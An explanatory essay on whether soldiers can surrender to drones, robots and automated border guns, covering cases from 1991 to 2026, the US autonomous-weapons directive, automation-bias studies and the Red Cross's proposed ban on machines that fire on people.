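### Surrendering to aircraft in 1991 and 2007

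In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri used a Pioneer, a small unmanned aircraft, to direct its guns at Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. When a second battleship, the Wisconsin, later flew its own Pioneer low over the island, the Iraqis knew the sound of the engine meant shelling would follow. We Are The Mighty's *This was the first time in history that humans surrendered* describes them waving handkerchiefs, shirts and bedsheets. The operator aboard the Wisconsin reportedly asked his captain what to do with them. The Pioneer apparently had no way to reply to the men. American ground troops captured them later, according to a photo caption from Aflo Images.

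This story is probably true in outline, though the bedsheets and the operator's question may be later additions. The Los Angeles Times' *THE GULF WAR : Giving Up* reported at the time, citing an American officer, that armed Iraqi soldiers had tried to surrender to a drone. The U.S. Navy also writes that people on the ground tried at various times to signal to the Pioneers of all its units. However, *Drone of the Day*, whose writer also wrote the book *Unmanned*, calls the story "completely debunked".

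In the same war, Iraqi tank crews showed flags of surrender to an American helicopter battalion. The helicopters held their fire so that ground troops could accept the surrender, as We Are The Mighty reports. Sixteen years later, an Apache helicopter crew from that battalion saw two Iraqi insurgents trying to surrender and killed them.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) reproduces the leaked military log of an incident near Baghdad on 22 February 2007. After a mortar attack, an Apache helicopter crew fired at two men's truck, then radioed that the men had come out "wanting to surrender". A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. The fuller extract in Common Dreams (2010) records that the men got back into the truck and drove north before the crew received permission to fire.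 A missile missed them and they ran into a shack, which the crew then destroyed with both men inside.

The crew had understood the men's signal and reported it, so better recognition would not have saved them. They died because headquarters had no way to take them prisoner and treated that as a reason to kill them. Driving away could have counted as an attempt to escape, which would have been a better legal argument than the lawyer's. But the men had apparently received no instructions, and they may have driven off because nobody had accepted their surrender.

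### Following a drone

In November 2022, Ukraine released a video of a Russian soldier surrendering to a drone. Nobody had planned the surrender, according to the Deccan Herald, but the Ukrainian military thought it could build on the idea. In December, the General Staff published a video in Russian explaining how to surrender to a drone (Balachuk, 2022, *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*).

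A soldier who wants to surrender first contacts a government project called "I Want to Live" and receives coordinates. He has to arrive on time and wait for a small drone. *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) quotes the next steps. The soldier makes eye contact with the drone and raises his arms. The drone moves up and down a few metres, then flies at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs low, it returns to base, and he stays where he is until another drone arrives.

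The appointment makes the operator's job easier because he expects someone to surrender at that place and time. The soldier can tell from the up-and-down movement that somebody has seen him.

For soldiers who cannot make contact beforehand, I Want to Live's *About the project* gives simpler advice. They should walk towards the nearest Ukrainian position, throw away their weapon, raise their hands, holding a white cloth if possible, and shout in Ukrainian that they surrender. They should approach the soldiers only when told to. This advice works only if a person is within earshot.

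Ruslan Anitin, a 30-year-old Russian soldier, surrendered near Bakhmut on 9 May 2023 without arranging it in advance. Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023) reports that a Ukrainian drone carrying ammunition was hovering above him. He threw his rifle aside, raised his crossed arms and asked not to be killed. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* that the operators had been about to open fire. The drone flew off, and Anitin could not know whether anyone had understood him.

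The operators feared a trap (DroneXL, 2023), but they held their fire and looked for a further sign. One of them wrote in Russian on a ration packet that the soldier should surrender and follow the drone, and they dropped it to him. He agreed with hand signals and followed the drone across no-man's land. Russian troops fired at his back, according to the Ukrainian commander quoted by Ukrinform (2023). Ukrainian soldiers took him into custody when he reached their positions.

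Later cases followed much the same pattern. Business Insider's *Video shows a Russian soldier surrendering by following written instructions* (2024) describes a man with raised hands beside a wrecked vehicle. A Ukrainian drone dropped him a note telling him to "follow the bird across the field". 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Ukrainian regiment near Pokrovsk used a drone with a loudspeaker to order three Russians to lay down their weapons, and that they followed the drone to the regiment's positions. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reports that a Russian drone helped a Ukrainian soldier reach Russian positions and surrender in June.

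### Ground robots

In July 2025 a Ukrainian assault brigade announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and the men in it. No Ukrainian soldier entered the area of the fighting, according to an essay from the US military academy at West Point that DroneXL (2026) summarises. Știrile ProTV's *Cu ce va înlocui Ucraina soldații pe câmpul de luptă*, which relays a CNN report, says two Russians surrendered and the pilot controlling the machines was kilometres from the front. If no soldiers went forward, the prisoners must have walked to their captors.

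A video from January 2026 shows the signal more clearly. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) describes three Russians leaving a shelter near Pokrovsk with their hands raised. They walk towards a robot armed with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. One of them is bleeding. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that a separate drone seemed to be watching them. The robot uses AI to find targets, but a human operator controls it remotely. The manufacturer published the video, and Kohlmaier found no independent confirmation of it. It is unclear whether any Ukrainian soldiers were nearby or who took the three men into custody.

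A heavier robot from the same company has been used much more like a sentry gun. It guarded a crossroads for six weeks with a 12.7 mm machine gun. A Russian soldier who wanted to surrender there would have had to walk towards the gun, as someone would at a border fence.

In April 2026 the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that "autonomous" platforms alone had taken an enemy position and that the soldiers holding it had surrendered, according to Darik News' *Зеленски*. He may have been referring to the 2025 operation. By "autonomous" he seems to have meant unmanned, since human pilots were still controlling the machines.

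In the largest claim, Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the east of the country. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that the offensive involved robots dropped behind Russian lines. The operators worked from command centres deep in Ukrainian-held territory, according to 24ur's *Vivaldi prinesel preobrat na fronti*, and a video of the prisoners shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding and checking them. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi*, the prisoners speak of hunger, exhaustion and threats from their commanders. The machines helped to cut the soldiers off, but there is no good reason to count all 250 as having surrendered to a robot.

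Armies and manufacturers released most of these accounts and had good reason to publicise successes, so the accounts don't show how often a person who signals surrender to a machine survives. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites a Ukrainian expert who says that Russia uses exploding drones that find and strike targets without an operator. No recorded surrender seems to involve such a weapon.

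### When an offer of surrender binds the other side

The treaties don't specify in detail when a surrender takes effect. In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan (2018) proposes a test with three conditions, drawn mainly from military manuals and a few known incidents.

First, the person must do something that clearly shows he will take no further part in the fighting. Laying down a weapon and raising the hands is enough, but retreating is not. The official commentary on Additional Protocol I adds that a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms while still carrying weapons. A gun programmed to recognize surrender only after the soldier drops his rifle would therefore be too strict.

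Buchan doesn't think a white flag is a legally recognised sign of surrender, because several states treat it only as a request to talk. That makes Ukraine's advice to hold a white cloth look risky, although according to the British manual, a white flag shown by individual soldiers has come to mean surrender in practice. The operator of a border gun doesn't need to settle this, because even if the person may only want to talk, that is a good reason to stop firing and ask.

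Second, it must be reasonable in the circumstances to expect the other side to notice the offer. In 1991 American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US government argued that attackers in the middle of an assault may not see a last-minute surrender or be able to stop in time. Buchan accepts that this can happen, but says a commander whose enemy is pinned down may have to check through binoculars or night-vision goggles before attacking. A border gun is usually closer to the commander's situation, since its cameras are already pointing at the person and he has little chance of overrunning it.

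Third, the person must submit to his captor and keep obeying reasonable orders. Buchan reads state practice as treating a refusal to kneel, lie down or stand still as a hostile act that ends the protection. This rule is harsh when the orders come from a loudspeaker, because if the person cannot hear them or doesn't know the language, his failure to obey is no evidence that he has changed his mind about surrendering.

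None of these conditions requires the attacker to be able to take prisoners. Buchan points out that the rule forbids attacking people who have surrendered but does not require anyone to detain them. He agrees with the scholar Adam Roberts that the lawyer's 2007 advice was "dogmatic and wrong".

Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) describes a stricter view, held by some lawyers, that soldiers on the ground can never effectively surrender to an aircraft because its crew cannot take them into custody. Under this view, a Russian following a drone would remain a lawful target until he reached Ukrainian soldiers. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who wrote the article and teach law at American military colleges, disagree. They compare the drone operator to a lone infantryman sent out to escort prisoners. They also argue that the drone doesn't have to be armed, because soldiers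 can surrender to an unarmed medic.

The comparison is imperfect because an infantryman can search a prisoner and a drone cannot. But the stricter view would have absurd results at a border, where a man could stand in front of a gun with his hands up, in full view of its operator, and remain a target only because the army had stationed nobody nearby. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quote the American manual's rule that an army may not refuse a surrender because guarding or caring for prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical. An army that has moved its guards to the rear should not be able to refuse a surrender because they are absent.

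If surrender takes effect when the person starts obeying the machine, the captor's duties to protect, feed and give medical care to prisoners of war also begin then. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether Ukraine would have to drop supplies to prisoners who were stuck on the way, or send medics to the injured. An army with an unstaffed guard post would face the same questions if a wounded man surrendered there in winter.

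Unlike the law of war, human-rights law may require an army to offer its enemies a chance to surrender where it controls the situation well enough to detain them, though Buchan considers the law unsettled. A guarded border outside active fighting would often meet that condition, so guns there may legally need a loudspeaker or another way to make the offer.

### Shots from his own side

An attacker has to consider who is shooting when a soldier surrenders. Anitin's comrades fired at him while he was obeying Ukrainian instructions, and he should not lose his protection because of a hostile act that was theirs. In the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag at Goose Green, and Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept the surrender. Buchan quotes an American military handbook according to which this was arguably treachery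 if the men with the flag fired, but not if other Argentines fired without knowing about the flag.

A person under fire may also drop to the ground, run sideways or refuse to go further. Buchan argues that a captor cannot order prisoners into danger and then treat a refusal as a hostile act. He cites British legal advice from the Falklands that troops could stay in their positions and tell surrendering soldiers to come forward, as long as this did not expose those soldiers to crossfire. By the same reasoning, a man who dives into a crater on his way to the Ukrainian lines has not tried to escape. A human operator may see the bullets landing around him, but software that checks only whether he keeps walking could classify him as disobedient.

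If a soldier who has surrendered comes under fire, his captors may shoot back at the people firing at him. The law accepts that this may also harm him, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A border gun that returned fire along a defector's path could kill him without anyone having aimed at him. If there is time, the operator should get him out of the line of fire before shooting back.

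### What a fixed gun would need

A fixed gun cannot fly up to a person who is surrendering, drop a note and lead him away, as a drone can, so its owner would have to provide other ways of answering and guiding him.

The gun should have a loudspeaker and a microphone so that its operator can talk with the person. Ukrainian operators have managed without hearing surrendering soldiers because they could interpret gestures and move the drone to reply. But someone who cannot follow a drone may need to say that he is wounded, that others are hiding behind him, or that he doesn't know where the mines are. The operator should also acknowledge the surrender visibly, for instance by switching on a light and turning the barrel away, because few people would trust a voice from a gun that was still pointing at them.

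The person then needs a marked place to go, within the operator's view but behind a wall or bank that shelters him from his own side, and a path to it without mines. The army could advertise the place in advance. United24 Media reports that Ukraine already distributes leaflets explaining how to surrender, some of which cover surrender to a drone. A small drone kept at the post could also lead him there. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte raise the problem of telling other friendly forces that someone on a roundabout route has surrendered. Along a border, the operators of every gun covering the path would need to know.

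Finally, someone has to come for the man who surrendered, which can be dangerous. 24ur's *Po zajetju ruskih vojakov* quotes a Ukrainian officer, Oleksandr Borodin, who said that during Operation Vivaldi some frightened Russians blew themselves up and tried to kill Ukrainian soldiers in the blasts. He also said that about half of the prisoners needed medical care. A robot could go out first to look for explosives, but soldiers would still have to search the surrendering man and treat his wounds. If they took hours to arrive, each operator going off duty would have to tell the next one that the man in front of the gun had surrendered.

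## The United States rule on automatic defensive fire and the new anti-drone guns

A man who surrenders to a fixed gun depends on an operator noticing him, so it matters whether an army's rules require the gun to have an operator. The United States has published fairly detailed rules on this in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover the South Korean or Israeli guns, or any gun that the civilian Border Patrol might put on the Mexican border. But its distinction between firing at equipment and firing at people is useful for judging any border gun.

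### Human judgment and the senior review

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing where the gun stands, when it is on and what it may shoot at. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained before the revision that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the same is true of the 2023 text. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was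 deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second.

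Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review. Their software may find, track, identify and rank targets, and may even time the shot. An American gun that waited for an operator to select each person would therefore avoid the senior review, but it would still need testing and an ordinary legal review.

The directive also exempts some weapons with a human on the loop. They may fire by themselves at "materiel targets" to defend a staffed installation, or a ship or vehicle with people on board. The attack must either leave very little time to respond or involve too many targets at once, and the operator must be able to stop the weapon. Naval guns that shoot down missiles are the classic example. Since 2023, the weapon no longer has to be at the installation it protects, as long as a network connects them.

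This exception is narrow. South Korea's planned guard posts, for example, would not count as installations with personnel, because nobody will live in them in peacetime. Under the American rule, a gun that fired automatically from an empty post would need the senior review even if it shot only at drones, unless it was protecting a staffed base nearby.

The directive doesn't cover mines at all. A modern version of East Germany's SM-70 would probably fall outside it.

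### From "humans" to "materiel"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let supervised weapons choose their own targets without senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version drops the reference to humans and limits the exemption to materiel targets. Both versions require senior review for a gun aimed at people on foot, but neither prohibits it.

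The change matters more for doubtful targets, such as a warm shape that a thermal camera finds but the software cannot classify. In 2012 a lawyer could have argued that the gun was selecting a heat source rather than a human. That argument no longer works, because an unidentified warm shape isn't materiel.

But the Pentagon uses "materiel" for military equipment such as tanks and aircraft, which often have people inside. So a supervised gun could arguably fire by itself at an armoured vehicle speeding towards a staffed post, and kill the crew, without any senior review. Critics had a slightly better basis for objecting to this under the 2012 wording.

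Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the dangers. This seems right for border guns, since officials may still approve a weapon that selects people as targets, a type many campaigners want to ban.

### What a border gun would have to pass

Suppose the US Army wanted a gun that fired by itself at anyone who entered a strip in front of a base. Under the directive, an operator who chooses only a general class of targets has not selected a target, so the gun would be autonomous. It would need the senior review even with a soldier watching it, because its targets would be people, not materiel.

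Before development, the officials would have to verify that the design allowed appropriate human judgment and took account of risks to people who were not targets. The gun would have to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it could not, it would have to stop or prompt an operator for input. The army would also need a preliminary legal review, protection against tampering, and plans to test the gun realistically against an enemy trying to defeat it.

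Before the army could use the gun, it would have to complete those tests and a full legal review. It would also need trained operators, controls they could easily understand, and a way to notice changes in the surroundings that could cause failures. At a border, one such change might be a new path that brings farmers into the strip.

Several of these tests are weak because they measure the gun against what its commander intended. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" mainly as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a commander meant to target everyone in the strip, shooting a defector with his hands up might not count as unintended. The directive never mentions surrender, so the legal review would have to address it, and should reject any gun that cannot avoid firing on people who are hors de combat.

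The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 text omits that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the senior review is. The Pentagon said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). After the revision, officials said that the review process had started but declined to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unwilling to discuss them. A gun that selects people as targets could have passed or failed the review without the public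 knowing.

### Pressure for a faster process

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have been published. The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires systems that people can monitor and correct.

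The Pentagon had already revised its targeting manual in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would replace a human in the loop with a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

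Anti-drone weapons are also getting quicker approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 28 September 2026 to finish legal reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Ten days may be enough to review a gun that shoots only at drones. If the gun can also aim at people, the lawyers have much more to consider, and an army should treat aiming at people as a new use.

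Congress may put some limits into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal duty, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass a final version.

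KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is among the directive's requirements for putting an autonomous weapon into service.

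### Who fires Bullfrog, Sky Sentinel and Tandem

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount from the American company Allen Control Systems, for its mobile air defences. The first contract is worth $6.2 million, according to the technology news site TechSpot. The mount weighs about 136 kilograms and carries an M240, a 7.62 mm machine gun with an effective range of 800 metres. The Marines plan to put it on light all-terrain vehicles, but someone could easily bolt it to a border tower. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* reports that the US Army also paid for work to fit it to combat vehicles and planned a large live test for October 2026.

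Bullfrog detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator, who must approve the shot. Its maker sells it as a defence against drones, but the company's video shows the gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company later told The Register that Bullfrog could identify and target people but could not attack them without human oversight. A representative said it has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets".

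If those protections work, Bullfrog is semi-autonomous under the directive and doesn't need the senior review, even for use against people. But the statement also suggests that only software prevents automatic fire. The directive classifies a weapon by whether it has a mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously, not by whether an engineer could add one. Just Security notes that armed forces already treat some weapons that could act alone as semi-autonomous only because of policy. If the Marines later enabled automatic fire at people, the modified gun would need the senior review. South Korea's Super aEgis II raised the same difficulty, since its buyers chose human approval but its automatic modes remained.

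Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is built to shoot down attack drones such as the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that Russia uses in large numbers. *Sky Sentinel*, a US Army paper (Serowik, 2026), describes a heavy machine gun with commercially available sensors and software that can "autonomously detect, track, and engage" such drones. Each gun costs about $150,000. "Engage" implies that the gun can fire by itself, but it is less clear whether Ukrainian crews let it do so or require an operator's order.

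There is similar uncertainty about the 12 automated turrets that Ukraine has put in Kyiv, some of them on bridges, to shoot down faster jet-powered drones. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes an air force spokesman, Yuri Ignat, as saying that they use AI "to eliminate the human factor". He could have meant aiming errors, the decision to fire, or both.

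The Tandem turret of Ukraine's border guards is easier to classify because a person gives the order to fire, which puts a human in the loop. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA reports that a radar network supplies data about approaching drones. The turret's software locks on to one, follows it, calculates its path and corrects the aim. The operator then chooses one of two types of machine gun and presses a button on an Xbox game controller to open fire.

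Published accounts of Sky Sentinel and Tandem mention only aircraft as targets. If the directive applied to Ukraine, Tandem would count as semi-autonomous. Sky Sentinel could fall under the exception for materiel targets if it defended a staffed base under supervision, even if it fired by itself.

### Why speed matters more for drones

A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour crosses a gun's 800-metre range in 16 seconds. A jet-powered drone at 500 kilometres an hour takes about six. If five of the slower drones arrive together, an operator has roughly three seconds to hit each one. Asking for separate approval for each drone may let some through.

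A person takes almost ten minutes to walk the same distance, which leaves the operator time to play a warning, call an officer and see how the person responds.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A drone cannot surrender, and a gun that wrongly shoots one down destroys a machine. Automatic fire at drones can still kill people when bullets that miss fall back to the ground, especially in a city such as Kyiv. Commanders can reduce that danger by limiting the directions in which a gun may fire, but no similar adjustment would enable a gun to detect whether a man walking towards it wants to fight.

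Speed sometimes matters against people too. A gunman may open fire without warning, or someone with a bomb may run the last 50 metres to a gate in ten seconds. A wall, a locked gate or a soldier who already has permission to shoot is usually the better defence against such attacks. A mass assault is the strongest argument for faster fire, but even then the software doesn't need to choose the targets. Under the directive, an operator may select a specific group, such as one attacking platoon, and let the gun engage its members. The operator would still have to keep watching, because some of the soldiers might surrender after he selected the group.

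### Whether pressing a button is a real check

An operator can still stop the shot by refusing to press the final button, so TechSpot goes too far in arguing that the press means little when AI has already selected, tracked and recommended the target. It is harder to know how often operators refuse when the machine is wrong.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen on board.

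Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and South Korea. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers.

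People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how the researchers described the algorithm also made a difference. This pattern is worrying for an army that gives its operators only brief training and a confident sales presentation. But the participants were members of the public, and identifying aircraft in a survey is much less serious than deciding to shoot someone.

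Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to that decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. More than 500 people took part in two experiments that simulated drone strikes. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember the mark and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decision.

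The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. Even so, when the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer more than half the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time. When the robot agreed with them, they became more confident.

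The task was deliberately hard, and it makes sense to seek advice when you can't remember what you saw. A border operator can usually look at the screen again, so he may be less easily swayed, though on a foggy night he may be about as uncertain as the participants were. Neither experiment tested trained soldiers who had watched the same software for months. Such soldiers might learn its typical mistakes, or they might stop checking because it was nearly always right.

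Operators of a gun such as Bullfrog may also carry a habit from drones to people. Against drones, they should usually approve fire quickly. If the same gun then presents a man on the ground in the same way, with the same button, they may respond just as quickly even though they have several minutes to decide.

### Making operators look before they fire

The directive already requires the interface to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and make it easy to switch functions on and off. These are sensible rules that help an operator understand the gun, but they don't require him to examine the target.

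One way to do that is to ask the operator for his own judgment before he sees the software's label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it relied less on wrong advice than people who received it with an explanation. They also liked these methods less, so an army might face complaints from its operators.

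Having operators decide before they see the software's advice is not enough by itself. Participants in both military experiments decided first but could still change their answers, and many in the drone-strike simulation did. A border gun could require an extra check when the operator switches from "don't shoot" to "shoot" after seeing the advice. For example, a second person who had not seen the software's label could examine the image. Israel's towers already require two people to release the gun, but the second usually hears the first one's opinion.

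The software could also describe what it detects instead of recommending an attack. The description "person, hands not visible" gives the operator a reason to keep looking, whereas he may simply agree with the label "hostile". Approving fire at a person should require a different control from approving fire at a drone, and the gun should never fire if the operator does nothing.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and attribute differences in how crews rely on automation partly to training and organisation. They recommend standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it. Training for a border gun should include examples of the software misjudging people, such as labelling an unarmed farmer as armed or a wounded man as hiding.

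Commanders can then check whether the training has worked by occasionally inserting recorded false targets, with the gun's firing circuit disconnected. Suppose an operator receives 200 prompts, ten of them false, and rejects only two of the false ones while approving the other 198. Without the planted targets, his record might look excellent. The share of false targets he rejects is a much better measure than the number of correct shots he approves.

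The Senate's draft bill would help investigators judge real incidents. According to Liang, it would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If a gun shot someone who was surrendering, the records could show what the software had displayed to the operator. If they included exact times, they could also show how long the operator had looked before pressing the button.

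## The proposal to ban machines that fire on people

Under the American directive, senior officials can approve a gun that picks out people and fires at them by itself. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments for a treaty that would ban such guns altogether. The ban would apply even if a soldier were watching the gun, because someone who can only interrupt the firing has not chosen the target.

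### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC's objection starts with how these weapons are triggered. A soldier switches the weapon on, and it fires, possibly weeks later, when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2021).

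The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends banning both autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force directly to people. Armies could still use other autonomous weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles, within limits. The ICRC's 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, lists limits on the kind of target and on the area, duration and scale of the operation. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require a person who can supervise them, intervene and switch them off in time.

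The legal reasoning depends on when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about this, but the ICRC thinks an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, since no human decides anything afterwards. On this view, the commander must judge at that moment whether every shot the weapon might fire would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays on. If the attack began only when the software selected someone, nobody would be there to carry out the duties that the law gives to people.

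A commander can make that judgement about a tank because its status is stable, but a person's legal status can change within seconds. In the ICRC's example, a sensor might mistake the movements of a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands for those of a soldier about to shoulder his weapon and attack. A person's status can also depend on his motive, which no sensor can detect. A civilian who steals weapons from a base in wartime is a lawful target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he means to sell them.

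The ICRC adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may amount to denial of quarter, especially if an army uses them in large numbers. A chain of automatic guns along a whole border, with no soldiers nearby, comes much closer to that description than a single gun beside a manned post, which might not meet it.

According to the ICRC, the ban on targeting people would mostly confirm what armies already do. They use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, usually with a person supervising. The exception is mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons and armies have used far less carefully. The ICRC wants states to act before automatic weapons aimed at people become common, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. That may already be getting difficult. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an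 Associated Press report from November 2026, cites activists who say drones that can strike by themselves have been used in a few conflicts.

### Which border guns the ban would cover

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed treaty wording that would bar states from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person in some other way.

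The table applies this to the weapons in the earlier sections.

| Weapon | What releases a shot at a person | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| SM-70 | The person touching a wire | Yes |
| SGR-A1 | An operator, according to Samsung | No, unless it has an automatic mode |
| Super aEgis II | An operator in one mode, software in two | Yes in the automatic modes, and possibly in all three |
| Roeh-Yoreh towers at Gaza | A lookout, after an officer releases a safety catch | No |
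| Turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub | A soldier picks the target and software times the shot | No |
| South Korea's planned guard posts | Probably an officer in a control room | No, as announced |
| Bullfrog | An operator who approves each target | No |
| Sky Sentinel | Published accounts mention only aircraft as targets | No, but the limits would apply |

The ban would not cover most existing border guns, because a person approves each shot. The ICRC's definition leaves out weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already chosen, and its position paper does not deal with software that advises a human. The towers at Gaza would therefore remain legal, although their operators have shot dozens of people. The ban would not protect someone who is shot because an operator's orders are too permissive or because the operator accepts a wrong label on the screen.

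The Super aEgis II is a harder case. Its maker said that all its customers chose the mode in which an operator fires. But the ICRC's wording covers weapons "designed or used" to fire at people by themselves, so the automatic modes might make the gun illegal even if nobody ever switched them on. This would be sensible, because an inspector can find out whether a gun has an automatic mode more easily than whether an army used it on a particular night. Whether the ban covered Bullfrog would then depend on how hard it must be to add such a mode before a gun counts as designed without one.

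The ban may also have a loophole. The United Nations definition, as its chair explained it, distinguishes a group that soldiers have picked out themselves from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. An operator could mark 12 men crossing a strip and let the gun fire at each of them in turn. If that falls outside the definition, a ban that uses the definition would not cover it, even if the ninth man raises his hands before the gun fires at him.

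An army might program the gun to aim at rifles instead of people, since a rifle is a military object. The ICRC's wording should prohibit this in most cases, because a gun that detects a rifle held by a warm body has a target profile that represents a person. The owner of a turret that fires sponge bullets automatically might have a stronger argument. The ICRC's definition covers any application of force, but the version that the United Nations group adopted in September 2026 refers to loss of life, so the owner could argue that the turret isn't meant to kill, although sponge bullets sometimes do.

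### Prediction and the limits on other guns

The ban on unpredictable weapons should cover the SM-70, although anyone could understand its mechanism. The ICRC's test applies to a weapon's effects as well as its mechanism, and the SM-70's owners could not know who would set it off.

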